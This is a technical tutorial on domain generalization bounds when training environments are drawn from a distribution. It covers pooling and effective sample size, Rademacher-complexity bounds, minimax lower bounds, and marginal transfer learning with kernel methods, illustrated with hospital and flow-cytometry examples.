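# Domain generalization bounds when training environments are drawn from a distribution

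## Environments drawn at random: the two-stage sampling model

Domain generalization is the problem of learning a predictor from data gathered in several settings and then using it in a setting that supplied no training data. Suppose N hospitals have each supplied labelled records containing past patients' lab results, vital signs and correct diagnoses. Another hospital, perhaps a small rural one, has supplied no data. Its doctors want to use the resulting diagnostic tool on their own patients, and they want to know what error rate to expect.

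The error rate at a new hospital may well be higher than at the N hospitals. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, point to laboratories that collect specimens by different methods or use different batches of chemicals, and to populations that differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes. A tool trained on Harvard's patients may do worse at Stanford than one trained at Stanford, and vice versa, which is why this is called the "Harvard-Stanford problem". We can't say how much worse a tool will do at the new hospital without some assumption that relates that hospital to the original N. If the N hospitals serve identical populations and the new one serves a very different population, even unlimited records from the N give little reason to trust the tool there.

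One can assume that all the hospitals, seen and unseen, are random draws from a single population of hospitals. This assumption makes it possible to prove upper bounds on the error at the new hospital, much as a random sample of voters supports conclusions about voters nobody polled.

### The model

An environment, written e, is one joint probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, such as the distribution of test results and diagnoses among one hospital's patients. (Many papers say "domain" or "task" instead.) The joint distribution factors into a marginal, P_X, which describes the mix of patients, and a conditional, P_Y|X, which gives the probability of each diagnosis given a patient's results. Hospitals can differ in the marginal if one serves an older population, or in the conditional if they record diagnoses differently.

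A predictor f turns an input into a predicted label, and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a price on each prediction. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from e.

Under the 0-1 loss, this is the long-run fraction of wrong diagnoses at that hospital, so "error" and "risk" mean the same thing.

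The data arise in two stages. Let Q be a probability distribution over environments.

1. Nature draws N environments, e_1 to e_N, independently from Q.
2. From each e_i it draws n labelled examples, again independently.

The new hospital is one more draw from Q. The learner sees the N × n examples and knows which environment each came from, but does not observe Q or any e_i directly. Equal sample sizes simplify the analysis but are not required in principle.

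Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this model to two papers by Jonathan Baxter, from 1997 and 2000. An earlier conference paper, Baxter (1996), had described the idea in Bayesian terms, with tasks drawn from an "objective prior" that a learner can infer by sampling tasks. The 2000 paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, replaced most of the Bayesian framework with error bounds of the kind used in learning theory, and allowed Q to be any distribution. In that paper, "environment" means the whole population of tasks together with Q, whereas most later work uses the word for a single distribution.

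Baxter's learner chooses a set of hypotheses H rather than a diagnostic tool for the new hospital. It is judged by the expected value, over tasks drawn from Q, of the smallest risk that any hypothesis in H attains on the task. The learner must still use labelled examples from each new task to find a hypothesis for it in H. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, studied the setting in which the new task has no labelled examples.

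Their motivating case is flow cytometry, a technique that measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in, say, a blood sample. Here each patient is an environment and each cell an example, and the label records whether the cell is of the type the pathologist needs, such as a lymphocyte. Pathologists assign these labels by hand, drawing lines and polygons on a succession of scatter plots. In the data that Blanchard, Lee and Scott used, from 35 people, lymphocytes made up anywhere from 10 to 40% of the cells. Still, some tendencies hold for everyone: lymphocytes score low on an attribute called side scatter and high on one called CD45. Variation around a common pattern is what makes it reasonable to posit a distribution over patients. (Their predictor also takes the new patient's unlabelled cells as an input, an idea that goes by the name of marginal transfer learning.)

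The two-stage model remains standard. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, still model environments as points drawn from Q, which they call a "meta-distribution", but they object that the usual theory ignores the geometry of the space those points belong to.

### How it differs from neighbouring problems

Ordinary supervised learning assumes examples that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), all from one distribution, with test examples from that distribution too. It is the special case in which Q puts all its weight on a single environment. Outside that case, it is tempting to treat the N × n records as one large i.i.d. sample, and this goes wrong because two patients from the same hospital share whatever is peculiar about it. Take a predictor fixed in advance and average its loss over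 all the records. The variance of that average is

Var(R_e(f)) / N + E[σ_e²] / (N × n),

where σ_e² is the variance of the loss within environment e, and the outer variance and expectation are over e drawn from Q. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose the predictor errs on 10% of patients in half of all hospitals and on 30% in the other half. With ten hospitals and 1,000 records from each, the average has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If each of the 10,000 patients had come from a separately drawn hospital, it would be 0.4 points. A million records per hospital would leave the first figure almost where it was.

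The two-stage model lets both the marginal and the conditional change from one environment to the next. Covariate shift, in which only the marginal changes, can be imposed as a restriction on which environments Q can produce, as Wang, Bai and colleagues do.

In domain adaptation the learner has data from the target environment at hand during training, usually without labels. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in a survey called *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, treat this access as the dividing line between adaptation and generalization. It changes the mathematics a good deal. The classic adaptation bound has the form

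target risk ≤ source risk + distance between the two marginals + λ,

where λ is the smallest total risk that any one hypothesis attains on source and target together. The learner can estimate the distance from unlabelled data on both sides. With no target data there is nothing to estimate it from, and so in the two-stage model no such distance appears. The common origin in Q has to do the work that measured similarity does in adaptation. The setting of Blanchard, Lee and Scott sits somewhat awkwardly between the two, since the new environment's unlabelled inputs do arrive, though only after training is over.

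Multi-task learning also uses several training environments, but it aims to perform well only on those environments. For example, hospitals in a network might share records so that each gets a better tool for its own patients, and the tools need not work at hospitals outside the network. Multi-distribution learning is similar, but seeks one predictor that does well on every distribution in a given list. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) observe in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that the theory of multi-distribution learning concerns the number of labelled examples needed, because the list is fixed, whereas generalizing to unseen environments raises the separate question of how many environments are needed.

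### Generalization bounds, uniform convergence and VC dimension

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a predictor's true risk, equal to its measured risk plus some slack, that holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. The simplest case has one environment and one predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on n patients then differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), which is about 1.3% for 1,000 patients and ε = 0.05.

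A learner, however, chooses its predictor by looking at the data, so the guarantee no longer holds. If 1,000 predictors guess by coin toss on ten patients, the probability that at least one gets all ten right is 62%, though its true error is one half. The remedy is uniform convergence, which means that the measured risk is within ε of the true risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. For a finite class H, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, add up the failure probabilities to show that log(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²) examples suffice for this with probability 1 − δ. At ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives 738 examples for a single predictor and 2,120 for a class of 1,000, less than three times as many. Under uniform convergence, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the hypothesis with the smallest measured risk, achieves a true risk within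 2ε of the best in the class. This is because the chosen hypothesis's true risk is at most ε above its measured risk, which is no larger than the measured risk of the best hypothesis, which in turn is at most ε above that hypothesis's true risk.

Most classes of interest are infinite, so counting hypotheses is useless for them. Bounds for these classes depend instead on how many ways the class can label a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Consider the rules "diagnose the disease if the marker exceeds a", one for each number a. They can label one patient either way. Given two patients with different readings, no such rule labels the lower one ill and the higher one healthy, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that diagnose when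 two measurements both fall inside a rectangle have VC dimension 4. They cannot shatter five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest also contains the fifth. For a class of VC dimension d, uniform convergence takes a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ)) / ε², and a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable in this sense. The explicit constants can be very loose. In the version that Baxter quotes, the slack for the rectangles at 95% confidence is 0.37 with 10,000 records and 0.044 with a million.

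Domain generalization needs this kind of argument at two levels. Within each hospital e, the measured error of every predictor f has to approximate its true error R_e(f). Across hospitals, the N values of R_e(f) are a sample for estimating how a predictor's error is distributed when environments are drawn from Q. Baxter's main theorem therefore has one condition on the number of tasks and another on the number of examples per task.

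### Three questions about a new environment

"Error on a new environment" is ambiguous because the new environment is itself random. It can mean the average risk, which is the expectation of R_e(f) over e drawn from Q. It can also mean the probability that R_e(f) exceeds some threshold τ, here called the bad-environment rate, or the largest R_e(f) over every environment that might occur. Three hypothetical predictors, with τ = 0.3, show how much these quantities can differ.

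| Predictor | Average risk | Bad-environment rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error 0.25 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error 0 on three quarters of environments, 1 on the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Error 0.1 on 99% of environments, 1 on the rest | 0.109 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second row is an example from Dwork, Hu and Shao, who use it to argue that a low average is the wrong goal when some error is unavoidable in every environment. The average still limits the share of bad environments. By Markov's inequality, which Baxter applies to bad tasks, the share of environments with error τ or more is at most the average divided by τ. For τ = 0.3, an average of 0.05 gives a bound of one sixth, while an average of 0.25 gives five sixths, which is a weak guarantee.

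The worst case is the most demanding of the three, and a good part of the literature defines domain generalization by it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, defines the problem as finding a predictor that works across all possible environments, given data from a finite subset. Random draws are poorly suited to that goal because an environment with probability 1/1,000 under Q is absent from a sample of twenty about 98% of the time. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop Q and let an adversary choose both the seen and unseen environments. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, so they settle for a relative one, in which the learner must do nearly as well on the unseen environment as the worst hypothesis that fits the evidence from the seen ones.

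### The premises

Apart from independent sampling within each environment, the model rests on these premises:

- The environments are independent draws. Knowing that one hospital is in the sample does not change the odds on which hospital comes next.
- There is one fixed Q. It does not drift while the data come in, or between training and use.
- The test environment comes from that same Q, independently of the training environments.

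The two-stage model does not require the environments to resemble one another, share a conditional distribution, or lie within some distance of each other, and Q can be any distribution. Particular theorems add conditions. For example, Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some hypothesis in the class has error below a moderate level, such as 0.3, in every environment.

Suppose a predictor is fixed before any hospitals are drawn, and then N hospitals are drawn for testing and one more for deployment. The premises alone make the N + 1 hospitals interchangeable, so the probability that the deployment hospital has a strictly higher error than all the test hospitals is at most 1/(N + 1), or 5% when N is 19. This bound depends only on the symmetry of the draws, not on any property of the hospitals, patients or predictor. The symmetry is lost if the deployment hospital is not drawn from Q.

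## Average error on a new environment and what pooling the data achieves

Pooling merges the records of all N hospitals and fits one predictor by ERM, ignoring which hospital each record came from. This is the right objective for the average risk, even when the hospitals differ. However, the merged sample carries much less information than you would expect from its size.

### The mixture identity

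Draw a hospital from Q, draw one patient from it, and forget which hospital it was. The patient's results and diagnosis follow a single joint distribution M, the mixture of all environments weighted by Q. For any fixed predictor f, write R_Q(f) for its average risk. Then

R_Q(f) = E_{e∼Q}[R_e(f)] = E_{e∼Q} E_{(x,y)∼e}[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_{(x,y)∼M}[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The last expression is the ordinary risk of f on one distribution. The steps use only the definition of R_e and the law of total expectation, so the identity holds no matter how much the environments differ. Dwork and colleagues (2025) point out that minimizing average error is therefore similar to standard learning, with the added advantage that the training data come grouped by environment.

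So the predictor with the lowest risk on M also has the lowest average risk. At a given input x, the conditional of M is a weighted average of the hospitals' conditionals, with more weight on hospitals that see x more often. The best single predictor follows the weighted majority, so it must make some errors where hospitals disagree. If half of all hospitals label a certain test result "ill", the other half label it "healthy", and all see it equally often, then any predictor that takes only x errs on half of those patients. More data won't reduce this minimum error, but information about the hospital might.

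The identity gives each draw of a hospital equal weight, but when sample sizes differ, a plain average over merged records gives more weight to hospitals that sent more of them. Blanchard and colleagues restore the equal weights by averaging the loss within each environment first and then across environments. If large hospitals differ systematically from small ones, the two methods estimate different quantities. Theirs estimates the error for a random hospital's patients, while the plain average estimates the error for a random patient in the merged file.

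### What a hundred thousand records are worth

We can derive the variance formula in the previous section for a predictor f fixed in advance. Its measured error at hospital e is R_e(f) plus sampling noise of variance σ_e²/n, so the total variance of the measured error, over the draw of both hospital and patients, is Var(R_e(f)) + E[σ_e²]/n. The N measured errors are independent, so the variance of their average is this total divided by N.

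Return to the predictor with an error of 10% at half of all hospitals and 30% at the rest, which gives a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between hospitals. Let each of the ten hospitals now supply 10,000 records instead of 1,000. A record drawn from M gives a wrong prediction with probability 0.2, so the variance of its loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Of this, 0.1² = 0.01 lies between hospitals and the remaining 0.15 within them. The variance of the estimated risk is

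0.01/10 + 0.15/100,000 = 0.001 + 0.0000015,

and the standard error is still about 0.032. An analyst who treated the 100,000 records as independent would compute √(0.16/100,000), or about 0.0013, which is too small by a factor of 25. The analyst would report an error of 20%, give or take a quarter of a percentage point, when the honest margin is more than six points.

The effective sample size is the number of independent records from M that would give the same precision. Here it is 0.16/0.0010015, or about 160. In general it equals

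Nn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between environments (0.0625 in the example). As n grows this approaches N/ρ, so no hospital can ever count for more than 16 independent records. The first 16 records from a hospital are already worth about eight, and the next 9,984 add fewer than eight more. The same 100,000 records spread over 1,000 hospitals would bring the standard error down to 0.0034. If instead one of the ten hospitals supplied 90% of the records, the plain average over the merged file would have a standard error of 0.09, hardly better than having a single hospital.

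The effective sample size depends on the predictor because ρ does. If a predictor has the same error in every environment, ρ = 0 and the effective sample size is the full 100,000 records.

### A bound for every predictor in a class

These calculations concern a predictor fixed in advance. For a learner that picks one from a class, the quickest way to get a guarantee is to keep only the first record from each environment. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, observe that the learner then has N independent draws from M, so ordinary learning theory applies with N as the sample size. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² environments are enough for ERM to come within ε of the best average risk in the class. Garg and colleagues call this "somewhat dissatisfying", because one would hope the other n − 1 records from each environment would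 help.

To use all the records, write R̄(f) for the mean of the true errors at the N training hospitals and R̂(f) for the mean measured error. Then

R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = [R_Q(f) − R̄(f)] + [R̄(f) − R̂(f)].

R_Q differs from R̄ because we have seen only N hospitals, and R̄ differs from R̂ because we have seen only n patients at each. Bounding either gap requires uniform convergence.

The usual tool here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Each of k data points gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the highest correlation between the signs and any predictor's losses, averaged over many draws of the signs. For a class of VC dimension d, it is at most a constant times √(d/k). The proof that relates it to the gaps pairs each point in the sample with a point in an imaginary second sample from the same source. Swapping the two points in a pair leaves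 the probabilities unchanged, so we can put a random sign in front of the difference between their losses. The expected value of the largest gap over the class is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

The argument applies once with hospitals as the data points, where the "loss" of f on a hospital is R_e(f), and once with patients, each twinned with another patient from the same hospital. The complexity over N hospitals is no larger than over N single patients from different hospitals, because averaging within a hospital can only make noise harder to fit. For the confidence level, replacing one hospital together with all its records changes R̂(f) by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent inputs strays from its mean when no single input matters much, then supplies the last term. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class,

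R_Q(f) ≤ R̂(f) + C√(d/N) + C√(d/(Nn)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where C is a constant. Only one of the three slack terms contains n. With ten hospitals and δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone is 0.39, and it takes 1,000 hospitals to reduce it to 0.039. That is very loose next to the standard error of 0.032 in the worked example, because the bound also has to cover predictors whose error swings between 0 and 1 from one hospital to the next.

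Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound of this form with somewhat different constants, and they let marginals and conditionals vary freely. They draw two practical lessons from it. First, a predictor meant for new environments should come from a simpler or more strongly regularized class than one meant for the old ones, since it can overfit to the hospitals as well as to the patients. Second, whole environments should be held out to set the regularization strength. Held-out patients from the training hospitals only help to estimate R̄(f), which tends to be lower than the error on new hospitals when the predictor was chosen on the training hospitals.

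*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the same paper, gives a high-probability bound that omits the confidence term in 1/√N. Its only confidence term is 5√(ln(3/δ)/(2Nn)), which can't be right. Suppose a class has a single predictor, so that both complexities are zero, and the predictor's error is 0.1 at half of all hospitals and 0.3 at the rest. With ten hospitals and a million records from each, the bound allows a slack of only 0.0023 at 95% confidence. It fails whenever four or fewer of the ten are high-error hospitals, which happens 38% of the time, because the measured error is then about 0.02 or more below the average risk. The paper's bounds on expected values don't have this problem, and its main argument uses those.

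Wang and colleagues (2026), who give the space of environments a geometry, repeat the faulty line and then prove a bound with a separate environment-level confidence term. This term also shrinks as 1/√N, but it is multiplied by a factor that depends on K, a lower limit on the curvature of the space in which the model represents its inputs, and on Inv, a measure of how close all environments are to a common reference distribution. In their argument, replacing one environment changes the largest gap by at most 2√2/(N × Inv × √K). The generic argument already gives a limit of 1/N, so the geometry gives a tighter one only if Inv × √K exceeds about 2.8. The bound also requires positive curvature.

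### Whether another method can beat pooling

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented pooling performed as well as specialized methods on its benchmarks. To see whether theory could explain this, Gouk and colleagues compared what pooling achieves with the best that any algorithm could achieve.

The usual argument that ERM comes close to the best predictor in its class also applies to pooled data. In expectation, the pooled predictor's average risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most the largest gap between R_Q(f) and R̂(f) over all f in the class. For typical classes, this expected gap is of order 1/√N + 1/√(Nn).

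For other algorithms, Gouk and colleagues use the minimax excess risk, which is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any algorithm can achieve, with the worst case taken over Q. They assume binary labels, the 0-1 loss, and a conditional P_Y|X that is the same in every environment. The shared conditional makes the lower bound stronger, because a problem that is hard under this restriction on Q is at least as hard without it.

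The proof combines two extreme kinds of Q. If Q contains a single environment, the learner has Nn independent examples, and the standard lower bound of order 1/√(Nn) applies. In the other case, each environment consists of one labelled patient repeated n times, so ten hospitals with 10,000 records each contain only ten distinct cases. The learner then faces an ordinary problem with a sample of size N. Suppose coin tosses determine the labels of 2N patients. The learner sees at most half of them and can only guess the rest, while the best predictor in the class fits some of the pattern by luck. The learner's error exceeds that predictor's by an amount of order 1/√N, so no algorithm can guarantee a better rate over all problems than pooling does.

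A hospital with one endlessly repeated patient is of course a strange hospital. In 2024, Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, proved a lower bound with a less degenerate construction. All their environments share the same m inputs and differ in the labels, and the learner knows each training environment completely, as if n were infinite. For a class of VC dimension at least m, and N at least as large as that dimension, the excess error on the mixture is still at least of order

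min( (m − 1)/(Nh), √((m − 1)/N) ),

where h measures how lopsided the environments' vote on each label is. When the vote is nearly even, the 1/√N rate returns. When a clear majority of environments agree, the bound falls to order 1/N, so this construction leaves room for faster learning in the more benign case.

In another experiment, models were trained on handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a degree that varies by environment, then tested on digits whose colour carries no information about the label. Random label flips limit accuracy in that test to 75%. Training on the pooled data reached 67.0% with four training environments, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192.

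Neither lower bound excludes a method that beats pooling by a constant factor, or by a wide margin on some particular Q. Gouk and colleagues therefore also study two restrictions on how far environments can differ:

- **Bounded distance.** If no predictor's risk differs by more than σ between any two environments, σ can take the place of the environment complexity term. Suppose every hospital treats a mix of the same two patient groups, and the share of one group is always between 40% and 60%. Then σ is at most 0.2, however few hospitals the learner has seen.
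- **Bounded density ratio.** If no example is more than B times as likely in one environment as in another, pooling's excess risk is at most 2B times the Rademacher complexity on all Nn examples, plus (B − 1) times its expected training error. Nothing here shrinks only with N. When the pooled predictor fits its training data perfectly, enough records from one hospital will do. With B = 3 and a training error of 0.1, though, this bound leaves an excess of 0.2 that more data cannot remove.

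They also prove lower bounds for these settings and again find little room to improve on pooling, although under the density-ratio condition the rates match only if the class can reach a low training error. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for a game in which an adversary reweights sub-groups of the data. Pooling, possibly with structured noise added, is minimax-optimal in that game.

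A designer can change the model class. In an experiment by Gouk and colleagues, each environment places a handwritten digit at one of 1,369 positions on a larger grid, and the total number of training images is the same regardless of the number of environments. A network built to ignore position needed very few environments, while a plain network needed far more. When the environments also rotated the digits, which neither network was built to ignore, the network that ignores position also needed more environments.

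### What grouping by environment makes possible

The lower bounds above are on the amount of data needed, not computing time. Garg and colleagues show that knowing which records come from the same environment can make some hard computations easy. They use the two-stage model and judge a predictor by its error on M, so they have the same target as pooling.

Several hospitals may apply the same diagnostic rule but miscode diagnoses at different rates, each below some known limit under one half. Merging their records gives a case of the Massart noise model, in which every example may have its own rate of label errors. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no efficient algorithm was known for that model, even for simple classes. Within one hospital the rate is constant, which makes the problem much easier for many classes. Their algorithm therefore sets aside one record per hospital, trains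 a noise-tolerant learner on that hospital's other records, and replaces the reserved record's label with the learner's prediction. With high probability, this produces N correctly labelled, independent draws from M, which can then be used to train an ordinary learner. The algorithm needs more records per hospital as N grows, because all N replacement labels must be right. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a constant number could suffice, but with one record per hospital the problem is the Massart model again.

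The second problem is learning a decision tree with s leaves over p yes-or-no attributes. The fastest algorithm cited for the general problem takes time p^{O(log s)}. A fast algorithm exists if all the examples in an environment fall into the same leaf, and hence share a label. For each environment with positive labels, it lists every attribute value that the examples have in common. It classifies a new input as positive if the input matches any of these lists in full. It never produces a false positive, and its expected error is below s/N + 2p/n. With 20 leaves, 50 attributes, 400 environments and 2,000 examples in each, this bound is 0.1. The assumption is severe, since it would require every patient at a hospital to have the same diagnosis.

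Their feature-selection result shows that grouping can also reduce the number of environments needed. The algorithm keeps a feature only if its correlation with the label is at least β in absolute value in every training environment, then fits a predictor to the remaining features. The result assumes that certain robust features determine the label, follow the same distribution in every environment, and have absolute correlations clearly above β. It also assumes that every other feature has an absolute correlation clearly below β in more than a tenth of environments. Under these assumptions, on the order of log(p/δ) environments are enough for any target error ε, and extra accuracy comes from more examples in each environment. This is consistent with the 1/√N lower bounds because a predictor that uses only the robust features has the same error in every environment, so its between-environment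 variance is zero.

Garg and colleagues tried a softened version of this rule to tell faculty pages from student pages on university websites. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on 2,054 pages from 100 others. They scored each of 547 words by its correlation with the label minus twice the standard deviation of that correlation across universities. This generally did better than choosing words by overall correlation. One of the words most correlated with the label was "19", because the files included header information and the student pages of some universities had been downloaded at 7 p.m. Four universities are far fewer than the theorem requires. With 547 features and δ = 0.05, the proof step that eliminates unreliable features needs about 110 environments.

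### What the average hides

Very different populations of hospitals can have the same mixture M. Suppose a diagnostic tool is always wrong about one group of patients and always right about everyone else. In one population, that group makes up a quarter of the patients at every hospital. In another, a quarter of the hospitals treat only that group and the rest never see it. The average risk is 0.25 in both, but at a new hospital in the second population, the tool will be either always right or always wrong. Dwork and colleagues raised this objection to using the average as a goal.

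With one record per hospital, no analysis could tell these populations apart, because in both cases the records are independent draws from the same M. With 10,000 records per hospital, the difference is obvious from the separate error rates, but a pooled analysis doesn't use them. Ten hospitals of 10,000 records each give an effective sample size of 100,000 independent records in the first population (ρ = 0) and ten in the second (ρ = 1).

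Even with unlimited data, minimizing the pooled error selects a predictor that is perfect at 76% of hospitals and always wrong at the other 24% over one with an error of 0.25 at every hospital, because the first has an average error of 0.24. Anyone who would choose the equally accurate predictor needs a different objective, such as quantile risk, which is the smallest error level that a predictor does not exceed on a chosen fraction of environments.

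## Using a new environment's unlabelled data to predict its labels

When a patient's test results x call for different predictions at different hospitals, a predictor that takes only x cannot avoid errors. A new hospital with no recorded diagnoses still has its patients' test results, which show what kinds of patients it treats and whether its laboratory's readings run high or low. Marginal transfer learning uses the distribution of these results, the marginal P_X, as a second input. Its decision function f(P_X, x) can therefore make different predictions for the same x at different hospitals. For any fixed P_X, f(P_X, ·) is an ordinary predictor, so the learner fits a rule that turns a marginal into a predictor.

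Because P_X is not known exactly, the learner substitutes the empirical marginal P̂_X, which puts equal weight on each unlabelled input from the hospital. It does this for both the training hospitals and the new one. Blanchard and colleagues define two versions of the average risk. One assumes that the new hospital supplies n_T unlabelled inputs. The other is an idealization in which f receives P_X itself, as it would in the limit of large n_T.

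### A threshold that moves

Suppose a blood marker reads high at half of all hospitals and low at the rest because their laboratories use different reagents. Each hospital's readings are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1, where m is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A patient is ill (label 1) exactly when their reading exceeds their hospital's mean m.

A fixed threshold t misclassifies the patients whose readings fall between t and m, so its error is |Φ(t − m) − 1/2|, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A threshold of 0 has an error of Φ(1) − 1/2, or 34.1%, at every hospital. A threshold of 1 has no error where m = 1 and an error of Φ(2) − 1/2, or 47.7%, where m = −1. Its average error is 23.9%, the lowest of any fixed threshold (−1 ties). Pooling over thresholds therefore selects a tool that makes no errors at half of all hospitals and does little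 better than chance at the other half.

A richer class of predictors helps somewhat. The two kinds of hospital disagree about every reading between −1 and 1, so the best single predictor gives each of these readings the label that is more common for it across all hospitals. It labels readings from −1 to 0 as ill, those from 0 to 1 as healthy, and those above 1 as ill. This rule is medically implausible, and it still errs on 13.6% of patients at every hospital.

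If we set the threshold at the mean of n_T unlabelled readings from the new hospital, the expected error on another patient there is arctan(1/√n_T)/π, or 6.3% with 25 readings, 3.2% with 100 and 0.3% with 10,000. The error approaches zero as n_T grows, and we need no diagnoses from that hospital.

If the learner knows from the training hospitals that m is always +1 or −1, it can do better still by estimating m as whichever value matches the sign of the sample mean. With four readings, the sign is wrong 2.3% of the time and the expected error is 1.1%, compared with 14.8% for a threshold at the sample mean. The new hospital contributes only its marginal, so the learner has to get the relationship between marginals and labels from the N training hospitals.

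### The reduction to supervised learning

For a predictor that takes only x, the average risk equals the ordinary risk on the mixture M. Blanchard and colleagues derive a similar identity for f(P_X, x). Think of Q as working in two steps: it draws a marginal P_X, and then a conditional P_Y|X from a distribution that may depend on P_X. The average risk is

E_{P_X} E_{P_Y|X given P_X} E_{x∼P_X} E_{y given x} [ℓ(f(P_X, x), y)].

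Once P_X is fixed, the draw of x does not depend on which conditional came with it. The two middle expectations can therefore trade places:

E_{P_X} E_{x∼P_X} E_{P_Y|X given P_X} E_{y given x} [ℓ(f(P_X, x), y)] = E_{(x̃,y)} [ℓ(f(x̃), y)], with x̃ = (P_X, x).

The right-hand side is the risk in a standard supervised problem whose inputs are the pairs x̃, so familiar facts about such risks apply. With two labels and the 0-1 loss, let η(P_X, x) be the probability of label 1 given both the marginal and the input. The best f predicts 1 when η exceeds one half, and any other predictor's expected loss is higher by |2η − 1| wherever it disagrees. Since a function of the pair can depend on x alone, the best such function never has a higher average risk than the best function of x.

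Standard bounds do not apply directly to these training data. All n pairs from one hospital share a marginal, so they are not independent. Once we fix the hospitals, pairs from different hospitals do not have the same distribution. The learner also trains on (P̂_X, x), where P̂_X is estimated from a sample that includes x, while the idealized risk uses the true P_X. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for finite samples.

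### When the marginal determines the conditional

The Bayes risk R*(e) of environment e is the lowest error that any predictor could have there, even one designed with full knowledge of e. Blanchard and colleagues give a condition under which a single f attains R*(e) in almost every environment e.

**Lemma 1.** Suppose that, for some fixed function F, P_Y|X = F(P_X) in almost every environment e drawn from Q. If f* minimizes the idealized average risk, then the error of f*(P_X, ·) in e equals R*(e) for almost every e drawn from Q.

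To prove it, note first that no f can have an error below R*(e) in any environment, by the definition of R*. Next, construct one that attains it. Given P_X, the function F supplies the conditional, and the two together fix the whole joint distribution. Let g be a Bayes-optimal predictor for that distribution and set f(P_X, x) = g(x). This f has error R*(e) in almost every environment, so its average risk is E[R*(e)]. The minimizer f* can't have a higher average than that. Its excess over R*(e) is thus never negative and averages zero, which is possible only if it is zero in almost every environment. ∎

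F exists in the threshold example because the marginal N(m, 1) determines m. The Bayes risk is zero in this example, but if the diagnoses were noisy, even f* would make unavoidable errors.

Blanchard and colleagues observe that their flow cytometry application implicitly relies on the condition, since the pathologist labels a patient's cells only by looking at how they are distributed. The condition is not guaranteed when a diagnosis is based on a biopsy or on the patient's later outcome.

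When the condition fails, unlabelled data can be useless. Suppose readings follow N(0, 1) at every hospital, but patients with positive readings are ill at half of the hospitals and patients with negative readings are ill at the other half. The marginal distribution of readings is the same everywhere, so f can do no better than a predictor that takes only x, and the average error is 50% for every f and any amount of data. One labelled patient from the new hospital would be enough to identify which rule applies there.

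Even when the marginals differ between environments, knowing the marginal gives no benefit if Q draws the marginal and the conditional independently, as Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*. η(P_X, x) then does not change with P_X, so the best f does not depend on P_X.

### The kernel algorithm

To learn f from data, Blanchard and colleagues use kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and equals the inner product of two feature vectors that represent them, often in a space of infinite dimension. Methods such as the support vector machine predict by a weighted vote of the training examples, where more similar examples tend to count for more. Here the inputs are pairs, so the algorithm needs a similarity between pairs, and it multiplies two simpler ones:

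k̄((P, x), (P′, x′)) = k_P(P, P′) × k_X(x, x′).

With Gaussian kernels, a past patient strongly influences the prediction for a new patient only if the two have similar results and their hospitals have similar marginals.

To compare marginals, the algorithm maps each distribution to its kernel mean embedding,

Ψ(P) = E_{x∼P}[k′(x, ·)],

which is the average feature vector of the hospital's inputs under another kernel k′. The inner product of two hospitals' embeddings is easy to estimate. It is the average of k′ over all pairs made up of one patient from each. If k′ is the ordinary dot product, Ψ(P) amounts to the mean of P, which would do for the threshold example. If k′ is Gaussian, distributions that differ in any way have different embeddings, so no information about the marginal is lost.

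The inner product of embeddings is linear in P, which would restrict how f can depend on the marginal. Blanchard and colleagues therefore apply one more kernel on top, for instance

k_P(P, P′) = exp(−‖Ψ(P) − Ψ(P′)‖² / (2σ²)),

and choose the f that minimizes

(1/N) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_j ℓ(f(P̂_i, x_ij), y_ij) + λ‖f‖²

over the space of functions that k̄ generates. The first part is the training loss with equal weight for each hospital. The norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that vary more sharply, and λ sets the price of that.

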